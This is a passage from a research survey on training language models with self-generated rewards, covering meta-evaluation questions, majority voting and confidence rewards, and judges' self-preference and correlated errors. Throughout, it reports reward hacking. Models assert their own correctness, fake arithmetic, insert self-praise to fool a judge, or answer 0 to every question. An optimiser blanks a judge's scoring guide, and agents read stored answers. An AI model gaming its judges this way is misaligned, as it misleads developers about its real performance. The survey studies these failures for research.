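Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data as a factor. If the judge learns from *M* comparisons and the model may move a KL divergence of *K* from its starting point, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. They proved this for a simplified model in which answer quality follows a normal distribution. The formula also fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the data are the limit, doubling the gain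 takes about *M*⁴ comparisons, which means going from 1,000 to a trillion. Moving the model further without more data then gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

### Asking the model whether it is right

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, replaced grades with yes-or-no questions. An evaluator reads a problem and a solution, and the reward depends on the probability it gives to the desired reply. With several evaluators *j* and questions *k*, the reward is

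*r* = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ Σₖ *w*ₖ log *p*ⱼₖ,

where *p*ⱼₖ is that probability and the researchers choose the weights *v* and *w*. Reinforcement learning then favours solutions that score above the average of six attempts at the same problem.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base solved school-level mathematics problems and graded its own solutions, using its current weights, by answering one question, "Is the answer correct?" It was never shown the correct answers, yet its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly matching a model rewarded for truly correct answers. Some of that gain probably came from better formatting, because the evaluator's instructions were to mark an answer incorrect if bad formatting hid it.

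Other questions changed other behaviour. When the evaluator was asked whether a solution was between 200 and 500 characters long, and was given the measured length, solutions became almost half as long with no significant loss of accuracy.

To discourage a kind of cheating, the researchers used another question, about whether the solution followed logically from the problem. They put the correct answer in the prompt during training and replaced it with a random answer during testing. Models trained only for correctness often invented reasons for the random answer. A model trained with the added question usually avoided this and was right more than 80% of the time.

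The researchers also combined rewards for known correct answers with questions about whether an answer relied only on a supplied text. On a separate test where the text contradicts common knowledge, accuracy rose to 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for rewards for known correct answers alone. But accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.0% on held-out questions from the training datasets.

Then Rentschler and Roberts continued the basic mathematics experiment far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Many solutions now just stated that they were correct, with claims like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Others repeated the final answer over and over. In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs $18 for free delivery, so the right answer is $3. The model gave $12 as the answer before doing any work,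 stated the current total as $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

The researchers also tried a panel of four judges, averaging the verdicts of the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found patterns that most of the judges accepted.

Giving the evaluator a few known answers worked much better. For a random share of the problems, the researchers showed it the correct answer before asking whether the solution was correct. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run when that share was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

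Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also explain why so few known answers are enough. If the evaluator accepts two solutions with probabilities of 99% and 95%, their rewards differ by only 0.04. If it identifies one of them as wrong and gives it 0.1%, the difference is 6.9, almost 170 times as large. The method does not rescale these differences, so one problem with a known answer could outweigh a hundred without one. The researchers did not test the logarithm explanation, and their evidence for the 1% figure comes from a small model on problems with whole-number answers. Essays have no equivalent of a known answer, so it is unclear how the remedy would apply to them.

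They also found little difference between an evaluator that changed with the model and a frozen copy, which seems to conflict with the experiment on flipped verdicts. A likely explanation is that a changing evaluator mainly amplifies errors, and this one made few errors on easy mathematics at first.

### Self-praise in a larger system

The same kind of flattery appeared when the Chinese company Alibaba trained a much larger system. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, June 2026) describes models that simulate computer environments. Given an agent's action, such as a command typed into a terminal, the model predicts what the computer would return. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The paper does not identify this judge as the model being trained, so this may not strictly be self-judgement.

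The model learned to praise its own work inside the predicted output, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both habits raised the score without making the simulation more accurate.

The team responded in three ways. First, they used a program to mark some of the predictions right or wrong, and combined this reward with the judge's scores in a ratio of one to nine. Second, they told the judge to require an exact match wherever the true output was predictable, so praise brought no reward in those cases. Third, they filtered the model's response so that the judge saw only the predicted output and not any self-praise in the reasoning.

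As with the known answers in mathematics, a small share of objective rewards helped to keep a much larger share of opinion-based rewards in check. The choice of question mattered here too, since training barely made progress when the team asked the judge only whether an output could have come from a real computer.

### When checking is easy

He and colleagues report a case in which a model's judgments stayed useful without any known answers. In the Countdown task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can use 3, 7 and 25 to reach 46 with 25 + 3 × 7. Finding an expression can take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation.

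The researchers trained two base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 of these puzzles. Each model wrote solutions, judged them right or wrong, and was rewarded according to its own verdict. Both reached higher accuracy than when rewarded for confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which they interpret as the model trying to exploit its own judging. The verdicts then recovered and stayed right more than half the time, while the true success rate kept rising.

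Success also depended on how well the model followed the judging instructions. The smaller base model improved with only one of two judging prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions improved with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

The contrast with Rentschler and Roberts' experiment probably arises because written solutions leave more room for persuasion than Countdown expressions do. A written solution can contain reassuring phrases and plausible but wrong steps, whereas an expression either equals the target or doesn't. But Countdown is only one task, and the mathematics experiment also seemed to be going well until the researchers extended it, so a longer Countdown run might have ended differently.

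He and colleagues classify this reward as external because it relies on answers being easier to check than to find. They argue that external rewards can scale because a compiler or proof checker does not become less reliable as the model improves. That is true of a program that evaluates the expression, but here the model judged the answers itself while its weights were changing, and its judgements did become less accurate for a while. The experiment is better described as self-judgement on an easily checked task. A few lines of code could have judged these puzzles without error, so the result matters most for tasks that a model can check easily but a programmer cannot write a rule for.

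## Training on agreement and confidence

Self-evaluation can guide training without the model explicitly grading its answers. Intrinsic rewards are computed directly from the model's sampled answers or the probabilities behind them, so there is no judge to mislead. A March 2026 comparison by He and colleagues divides these rewards into those for agreement among several answers and those for confidence in a single answer.

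### Computing the rewards

The best-known agreement reward is the majority voting that Shafayat and colleagues used. The developers of TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, used it too. If *m* is the most common final answer to a question, each answer *y* earns

*r*(*y*) = 1 if its final answer is *m*, and 0 otherwise.

Confidence rewards also work where answers have no short final form to compare. One of them, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from a blind guess. Let *T* be the number of tokens in the answer, *p*ₜ the model's distribution over possible tokens at position *t*, and *U* the distribution that gives every token the same probability. Then

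*r*(*y*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ KL(*U* ‖ *p*ₜ).

If there were only two possible tokens, an even split would score 0 and a 99% to 1% split would score about 2.3 bits.

Token-level entropy rewards low average entropy in the same distributions. Sequence-level entropy, despite its name, is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Sequence probability multiplies the tokens' probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms, so it has the bias towards short answers that Huang and colleagues encountered. If every token has a probability of 90%, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, although their average log-probabilities are equal.

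All these rewards depend on the model being more consistent or more confident when it is right, but they do nothing to keep that true.

### Why a wrong majority grows

He and colleagues work out what majority voting does to a model's answers to a single question. Suppose each update maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. At the best solution, *r*(*y*) − β log(π′(*y*)/π(*y*)) has the same value for every answer, where π is the current model and π′ the updated one. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving some probability to that answer would improve the total. Solving for π′ gives

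π′(*y*) = π(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, so a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If the model then votes again and the same answer wins, its odds grow by the same factor again.

Suppose β = 1 and the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various other answers the remaining 25%. The wrong answer wins the vote, so a full update multiplies its odds of 2 to 3 by e (about 2.72), raising its share to 64%. Two more full updates raise it to 83% and then 93%, while the right answer falls from 35% to 21%, 10% and 4% over the three updates. A lead of five percentage points was enough to nearly eliminate the right answer. If the right answer had started with that lead, the same updates would have raised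 it to 93%.

In real training, each batch moves the model only part of the way to the full update, but repeated steps can still change it a lot. The researchers trained a model on four problems separately, sampling 1,024 answers at each step to make the vote reliable. The majority answers started with shares of only 7% to 15%, and after 50 steps each had a share above 98%.

The researchers prove that under majority voting, the share of the majority answer converges to 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the full update. The combined share of the other answers then shrinks geometrically, eventually by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step if every update is complete, and more slowly otherwise. For most of the confidence rewards, the researchers only sketch a proof, based on the fact that these rewards are higher for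 answers the model already finds likely. Self-certainty doesn't fit the sketch, because a single unlikely token can appear in a very confident distribution.

The KL penalty in this theorem does not keep the model near its starting point, because each update measures the distance from the latest version rather than the original. A penalty tied to the original model would stop the wrong answer in the example at 64%, but developers normally choose a β far below 1. With the 0.005 that He and colleagues tried, the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of e^200, which is effectively no limit. In their experiments, the penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. They attribute this to a conflict between the reward and the penalty, but the small β seems a simpler explanation.

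The theorem also treats each question in isolation. Under that assumption, accuracy would settle at the share of questions on which the original model's majority answer was right, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single answer. In practice, the same weights answer every question, so training on one question changes the answers to others, and accuracy can end up well above that level or close to zero.

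### The rise and the fall

Shafayat and colleagues found both outcomes in 2025. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, roughly doubled its accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems. With the two smaller training sets, its best accuracy essentially matched what training with correct answers achieved. With the largest set, it improved just as fast at first, but peaked at about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed as described earlier.

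When a model is rewarded for agreement among its own answers, the best possible strategy is to give the same answer to every question, because this earns the maximum reward every time. Collapse is therefore a result of optimising successfully for agreement, and avoiding it depends on the actual mathematics being easier for the model to learn than the constant answer.

He and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on about 17,000 competition problems. Majority voting at first matched or beat training with correct answers, but then accuracy on three competition tests fell while the reward kept rising. To find out whether bad settings were the cause, they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for updates, the KL penalty and the number of answers per question for five rewards. Almost every setting eventually made the model worse. When they combined the most stable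 settings, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

Training was less stable when each vote included more answers. With 32 answers per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for a full pass of about 270 steps. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, so it also reinforces that answer more consistently.

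The five rewards failed in different ways, most of which follow from their formulas. Rewarding sequence probability made answers too short to contain the reasoning. Both entropy rewards produced repetitive text, because a reward averaged over tokens rises when the model adds predictable ones. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass. The voting reward doesn't depend on an answer's wording, so padding or shortening the text doesn't directly raise it.

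The researchers also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using sequence-level entropy as the reward. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more certain of an answer that was already right or already wrong.

### Why fewer problems are safer

A reward that ruins a model trained on thousands of problems can be fairly safe for one trained on a few dozen. He et al. trained on random samples of between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Repeating the 32- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds gave the same results.

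Part of the reason is that once all the model's answers to a question agree, each earns exactly the average reward, and the question no longer changes the model. Shafayat and colleagues used this to explain why training on the 30 problems of a single competition did no damage, even though the model ended up giving one fixed answer to nearly every problem. With so few problems, the model's answers soon agree on all of them, and training effectively stops. In a large set, the answers to some questions still differ, so the model can always gain more reward from a shortcut that works on every question.

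The other part is how much the model changes. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice as large. He and colleagues think the model mostly memorises its answers to a small set without changing its general behaviour.

This makes intrinsic rewards more useful for test-time training, where a developer trains a model on the same questions it has to answer. He et al. did this with 40 competition problems, and accuracy rose on those problems and on a separate test. The benefit can be modest, though. Shafayat et al. compared majority votes before and after test-time training and found that most of the gain came from taking a vote, which doesn't require changing the model.

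Training on easier problems also helps. Without using any correct answers, Shafayat and colleagues selected the third of their large set on which the model's answers agreed most often. The model trained on this subset for three passes without reward hacking and did about as well as one trained on the full set with correct answers. But this approach relies on problems the model can already mostly solve. A system meant to go beyond human knowledge would need to learn from problems it usually gets wrong, where voting is least reliable.

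### Which models benefit

Some models last much longer than others before collapsing. He and colleagues define the collapse step as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that correct answers would have given. With settings chosen to speed up the process, seven models from three families collapsed between steps 14 and 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The collapse step predicted those gains at least as well as a common alternative, the increase in a model's success rate when it has 256 attempts instead of one.

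They suggest using this to choose which model to train, since finding the collapse step took 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They also list it as needing no correct answers, which is true of the training but not of the measurement as they define it, because checking whether a reward is right requires knowing the answer. A developer could perhaps watch for a sudden jump in agreement instead. Seven models tested on the 30 problems from one competition are also weak evidence for a general predictor.

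*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared models from the Qwen and Llama families in mathematics and science. Only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training kept improving under majority voting. The others failed, sometimes after a temporary gain. Self-certainty eventually led to collapse in every setting, even though He and colleagues had found it one of the most stable rewards. The two teams used different models and training settings, so a reward that appears stable in one study may not be stable in another.

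Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846 it was giving 0 as the final answer to every question. On a problem about a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, and on one about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula. In both cases it then answered 0 and earned the full reward, because all its other attempts had also ended in 0. The model could evidently still solve these problems but had learned to replace its solution with 0 at the last step. This suggests that a developer might recover some of the model's performance, though Rahman and colleagues did not try.

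Models tended to benefit more from training if their written reasoning beforehand supported their final answers, as judged by another language model. Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not justify them, which suggests memorisation. Variety in the answers did not predict success. Llama's solutions to the mathematics problems it trained on were more varied than Qwen's, yet it learned less that carried over to new problems.

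The researchers then tried to fix this in a small Llama model by training it first on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with long worked solutions. After that, majority voting improved the model, but voting failed when they used the same problems with the reasoning removed from the solutions. They had kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so the fix works by adding a good deal of checked material before the label-free stage begins.

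### Taking the labels from somewhere else

Wrong pseudo-labels alone do not explain the collapse. Rahman and colleagues also trained models on fixed labels in which they had replaced some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Yet one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, collapsed on science questions when its labels came from its own votes, which changed as it trained. As in the earlier experiment with a frozen judge, fixed errors seem to do much less harm than errors the model can influence.

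This suggests keeping the labels separate from the model being trained. In the simplest version, each problem's label is the majority answer from the original model, and it never changes. Shafayat and colleagues found that this kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the labels. The drawback is that the labels can't improve as the model does.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for a compromise in *Co-rewarding*, which describes three variants of one method. Variant I uses another model, Qwen3-32B, to rephrase each question. The majority answer to each version then serves as the label for the other, so a shortcut that depends on the wording of one version should earn less. In variant II, the labels come from a "teacher", a copy of the model whose weights are a slowly moving average of the weights in training. At first, each step combines about 99% of the teacher's weight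 values with 1% of the current model's, and later the teacher changes even more slowly. Variant III combines the two variants.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four mathematics tests after training Qwen3-8B-Base on about 14,000 competition problems.

| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school level) | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
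| Majority voting | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Self-certainty | 82.0 | 77.6 | 49.9 | 15.0 |
| Co-rewarding I | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Co-rewarding II | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Co-rewarding III | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
| Correct answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

Variants II and III beat majority voting on all four tests. They also beat training with correct answers on the school-level problems, but did much worse than it on the hardest ones. On the AIME 2024 competition, the best variant scored 17.7%, compared with 24.6% for training with correct answers. Correct answers seem to help most on problems where the model's own votes are least likely to be right.

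Rephrasing did not reliably prevent collapse. Variant I remained stable when Zhang and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, but it collapsed on the larger set. The same weights produce both sets of labels, so a model that always answers 0 would give the same answer to the rephrased questions. The slow teacher remained stable on both problem sets, but it only delays the feedback, since any error that persists in the model eventually enters the average. The runs lasted roughly 300 steps, and a well-tuned run of plain majority voting can last longer than that before it collapses.

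*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the copy with a different model. Two models with no shared weights train at the same time, and each earns a reward for matching the other's majority answer. Models from different families made fewer of the same mistakes before training and continued to disagree on more problems during it, while two models from the same family soon agreed on almost everything. In one comparison, training with a partner remained stable while TTRL collapsed. The method improved the original models by 3.0–7.9% on average across seven benchmarks and beat the best earlier label-free methods by 0.8–2.0%.

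Suppose the model from the earlier example, which favours the wrong answer by 40% to 35%, trains with a partner that favours the right one by 50% to 30%. Each model's vote pushes the other towards its own preferred answer. If both move in small steps at the same speed, the model with the narrower lead switches its preferred answer first. Here that is the model that was wrong, and from then on both reinforce the right answer. If the leads were reversed, the partner would switch to the wrong answer instead.

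Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the same assumption as majority voting, that models are more decisive when they are right. A partner model may correct only the mistakes that the two don't share, so two models that always answer 0 would still earn the full reward. Models from different families may share many mistakes on the hardest problems, especially if they learned from similar text.

### Learning, or bringing out what was there

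Even the early gains may not come from information the votes provide about which answers are correct. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 72.4% of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 27.8% of a set of much easier school-level problems. A model that can solve the competition problems can almost certainly solve the easier ones, so most of the low score must come from how it presented its answers or from not stopping after giving one. Training with majority voting then raised the school-level score to 91.7%, but surely little of that gain came from learning new arithmetic.

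Rahman and colleagues provide similar evidence from training with correct answers. Training on just eight problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by almost 30 percentage points. A run with 2,048 problems had done no better at the same point in training. Eight problems can't contain much mathematics, so training probably brought out abilities the model already had. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained about 11 points from eight problems.

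According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao et al., 2025) found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved models as much as correct ones did, although methods that worked on one model family often failed on others. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so if it can produce the same gain in a particular model as majority voting, the gain from voting is weak evidence that the votes were accurate.

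In a test of majority voting, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and trained the model with those answers as labels. After the first 100 steps, none of the labels was correct. The model still improved on two separate competition tests. One possible explanation is that rewarding a consistent final answer also encourages the model to finish its reasoning and state a result in the expected form, which helps on other problems.

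In another experiment, training on six problems that the model mostly got wrong led it to solve two problems it had never trained on. The answers to both had also changed from wrong to right in the single-problem runs. The model was evidently close to solving them already, so they are an easy test of whether improvement spreads.

One result suggests that training does more than make the model repeat its original majority answers. A study by He and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. After training, single answers were right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the original model's majority vote over 1,024 answers. That is a difference of about five problems. For a smaller model, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%. If the majority answer to every question had stayed the same, as the theorem assumes, neither model could have gained this much.

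The TTRL paper concludes that TTRL makes the models more capable. That describes the scores fairly, but the source of the improvement is still unclear. The models could have learned better habits on some problems that changed the majority answer on others, and wrong votes can teach those habits too. The test also has only 30 problems, and the paper mentions concerns about contamination, meaning that some models may have seen test problems before.

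A more informative experiment would compare majority voting with random rewards, using the same model, problems and number of steps, and then repeat the comparison on another model family. Only the extra improvement from majority voting would be evidence that the model learned something from the votes. On present evidence, that difference is probably largest for models that are already good at a subject, which can also train longest before collapsing.

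## The errors models make when judging their own work

A self-training loop depends on judgments that nobody checks while the loop runs. Researchers can check them afterwards on tasks with known answers, and these checks have exposed three main weaknesses. Models sometimes favour their own work unfairly. They make many of the same mistakes as the models they judge. They also miss errors when they lack the information needed to detect them.

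The damage depends on how common these errors are, and also on whether they follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge scores each answer by its true quality, plus a bonus of 0.2 if the answer sounds confident, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a single answer, the noise is usually much larger than the bonus. Over 10,000 confident answers, the average noise is only about 0.01, but the average bonus is still 0.2. In general, if a judge has a fixed bias *b* and independent noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average of *n* verdicts is

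*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Collecting more verdicts shrinks only the second term.

Training combines thousands of the model's verdicts on its own answers. Random errors in those verdicts push the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. But a scoring bonus for confident wording pushes the weights the same way every time, so the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

Random errors still do some harm because, as Hu and Tang found, a loop that keeps only the highest-scoring results favours lucky ones. A systematic error becomes a training target only if it rewards something the model can learn to produce, such as confident wording, which can raise the score on every problem. That may be why the Qwen models in Rahman and colleagues' experiments tolerated so many fixed wrong labels, since learning a wrong answer to one problem doesn't help a model score higher on the next.

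### Do models favour their own answers?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose the better summary from pairs containing one of its own and one by another model or a person, without seeing who had written them. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

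When two models judged the same pairs of their summaries, their average preferences for their own work added up to more than 1. The researchers took this as evidence of bias, since the two models can't both be better. But a poor judge could produce the same result without favouring itself. If GPT-4's summaries were better 80% of the time and GPT-3.5 could only guess, their preferences for their own work would be 0.8 and 0.5, a total of 1.3.

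GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but accepted that the correlation doesn't prove it.

Later researchers tried to separate a model's unfair preference for its own answers from cases where those answers really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent judgement of quality from the score a model gives its own response. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming that have checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others.

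Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, compared its own answers to competition mathematics problems with other answers. In pairs where exactly one answer was right, the model was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because the model's own answer was rarely wrong. Suppose the model makes 1,000 such comparisons, and its own answer is right in 960 of them and wrong in 40. If it chooses its own answer in 920 of the 960 and 34 of the 40, it is correct 96% of the times it chooses its own answer, but it misses 85% of its own errors. The second figure matters more for self-training because judging is supposed to remove those errors.

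Choosing its own wrong answer does not prove that a model favours itself, though. It got the question wrong, so it may not know enough to recognise the right answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. For each question that a judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and asked it to judge again. The difference between the two results is the part of the preference that depends on authorship:

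Δ = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses another model's inferior answer).

When this control was applied to the set-ups of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded it. On news summaries, the control reversed the original finding. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior ones, by 18 percentage points on one set of articles and 23 on the other.

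Some favouritism remained, mostly in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers about 20 points more often than other models' wrong answers in competition mathematics, and 19 points more often on general knowledge. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 and 50 questions. *UDA* (2025), which proposes a way to correct biased judges, found that some models overrated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

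Telling a model who wrote the work it is judging has a clearer effect on its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared pool, so that writing style could not reveal the author. Without labels, the models no longer favored their own sets. Labeling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of who had actually chosen it.

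In self-training, a model usually chooses among answers it wrote itself, so a bias towards its own work over other models' cannot distort the choice. The bias becomes a problem when a training loop includes answers from other sources, or when a developer asks a model whether it is better than a rival. Hiding the author's name is an easy precaution. The larger problem in these results is the failure to recognise wrong answers, which affects every loop that relies on self-judgement.

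### Different models, same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so a developer who uses one model to check another may miss errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

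Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. The same pattern appears in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, where Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of similarity that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. It is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp).

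Here *c*_obs is the chance that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give each option and averaged over all questions. *c*_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

Two models might each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would both be right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so *c*_exp is 0.52. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5.

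The researchers asked nine models to judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how accurate the models were and how similar they were to each judge. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model 51%.

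Kim and colleagues show how this can happen without favouritism. They used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Less accurate models scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. More accurate models lost marks for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong. The judge itself would get full marks, because the key consists of its own answers.

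Both teams found that errors grew more alike as models improved. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, so similarities between models from the same developer do not explain the trend. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models released by early 2025.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem has continued. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared newer judges' verdicts with human ones on 5,003 items, each pairing a piece of work with one criterion. Two of the judges, Jev and the Decider, are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no reasoning. The other three were fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict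 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Part of that overlap may come from the human labels. On most of the criteria with graded levels, Jev and the language models gave lower marks on average than people did, possibly because the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. The human raters also disagreed with each other, and on one set of essays individual raters matched the other raters' average only 51% of the time. The judges may therefore share a stricter reading of the scale as well as real mistakes, and training on their scores would reinforce either one.

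### Errors that a judge cannot see

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues argued that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A model checks its answer with the same knowledge it used to write it, so it may keep a mistake or even change a right answer to a wrong one.

This finding is weaker for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, but it still holds. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length, and found that the reasoning versions were the least likely to defend their own wrong answers on mathematics and general knowledge. When Roytburg and colleagues tested shorter reasoning with their control, the part of the preference that depended on authorship fell in some models and rose in others, including several Qwen models. Reasoning seems to make models better judges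 in general, but not reliably more impartial. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their tests with high reasoning effort, and the judges still shared their errors.

Longer reasoning can help only if the judge has the information it needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price per square foot.

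One study varied what a judge saw on seven public benchmarks. On one of them, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more made far less difference than supplying the source.

In one test of following instructions, a system revised its answers in response to a judge's feedback. Its first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the revised answers met only 70%, and more rounds made them worse. When the system was asked to revise without feedback, its answers met 87%. When it was given a complete and accurate list of the failures, they met 90%.

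The feedback was almost as harmful when the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements as in the extreme test that hid the whole task. Feedback from a judge that lacked the source also lowered accuracy on factual questions, although on arithmetic the loss was too small to distinguish from chance. The 87% result suggests that a model can sometimes improve its work unaided, but feedback that points to nonexistent errors is worse than no feedback.

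Kumar and colleagues derived many of their predictions from cybernetics, the study of how systems control themselves. They wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81. Only 32 of those met the standard they had set, so the measurements are better evidence than the theory.

### What happens when a system optimises against these errors

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems that rewrote their own instructions to raise their scores. Most of the work was reviewing contracts and checking legal compliance. Wahi also had a model rate code and found that it rewarded clear names and helpful comments but missed faults that would appear when the code ran. An optimiser that rewrites instructions can exploit this pattern, and Wahi argues that it will favour instructions that benefit from the judge's errors, so the errors will not average out.

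One optimiser was supposed to make a judge agree more closely with human ratings, but it replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output then contained no ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's original ratings, many of which were 4s and 5s. The average error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

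This is good evidence that optimisation finds weaknesses in a scoring system, but the weakness here was in the software that handled missing ratings. In another failure, agents with a true success rate of 68% got perfect scores by reading stored answers, which also had little to do with a model's judgement.

The study is also limited because all the systems used models from one family, most results came from single runs, and the test sets held between 9 and 100 cases. For the code ratings, senior engineers had labelled only 15 of the 54 directories. As Wahi acknowledges, a model adjusted to match the engineers' scores labelled the other 39, so much of the apparent agreement with people is agreement with another model.

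### Which remedies work against which errors

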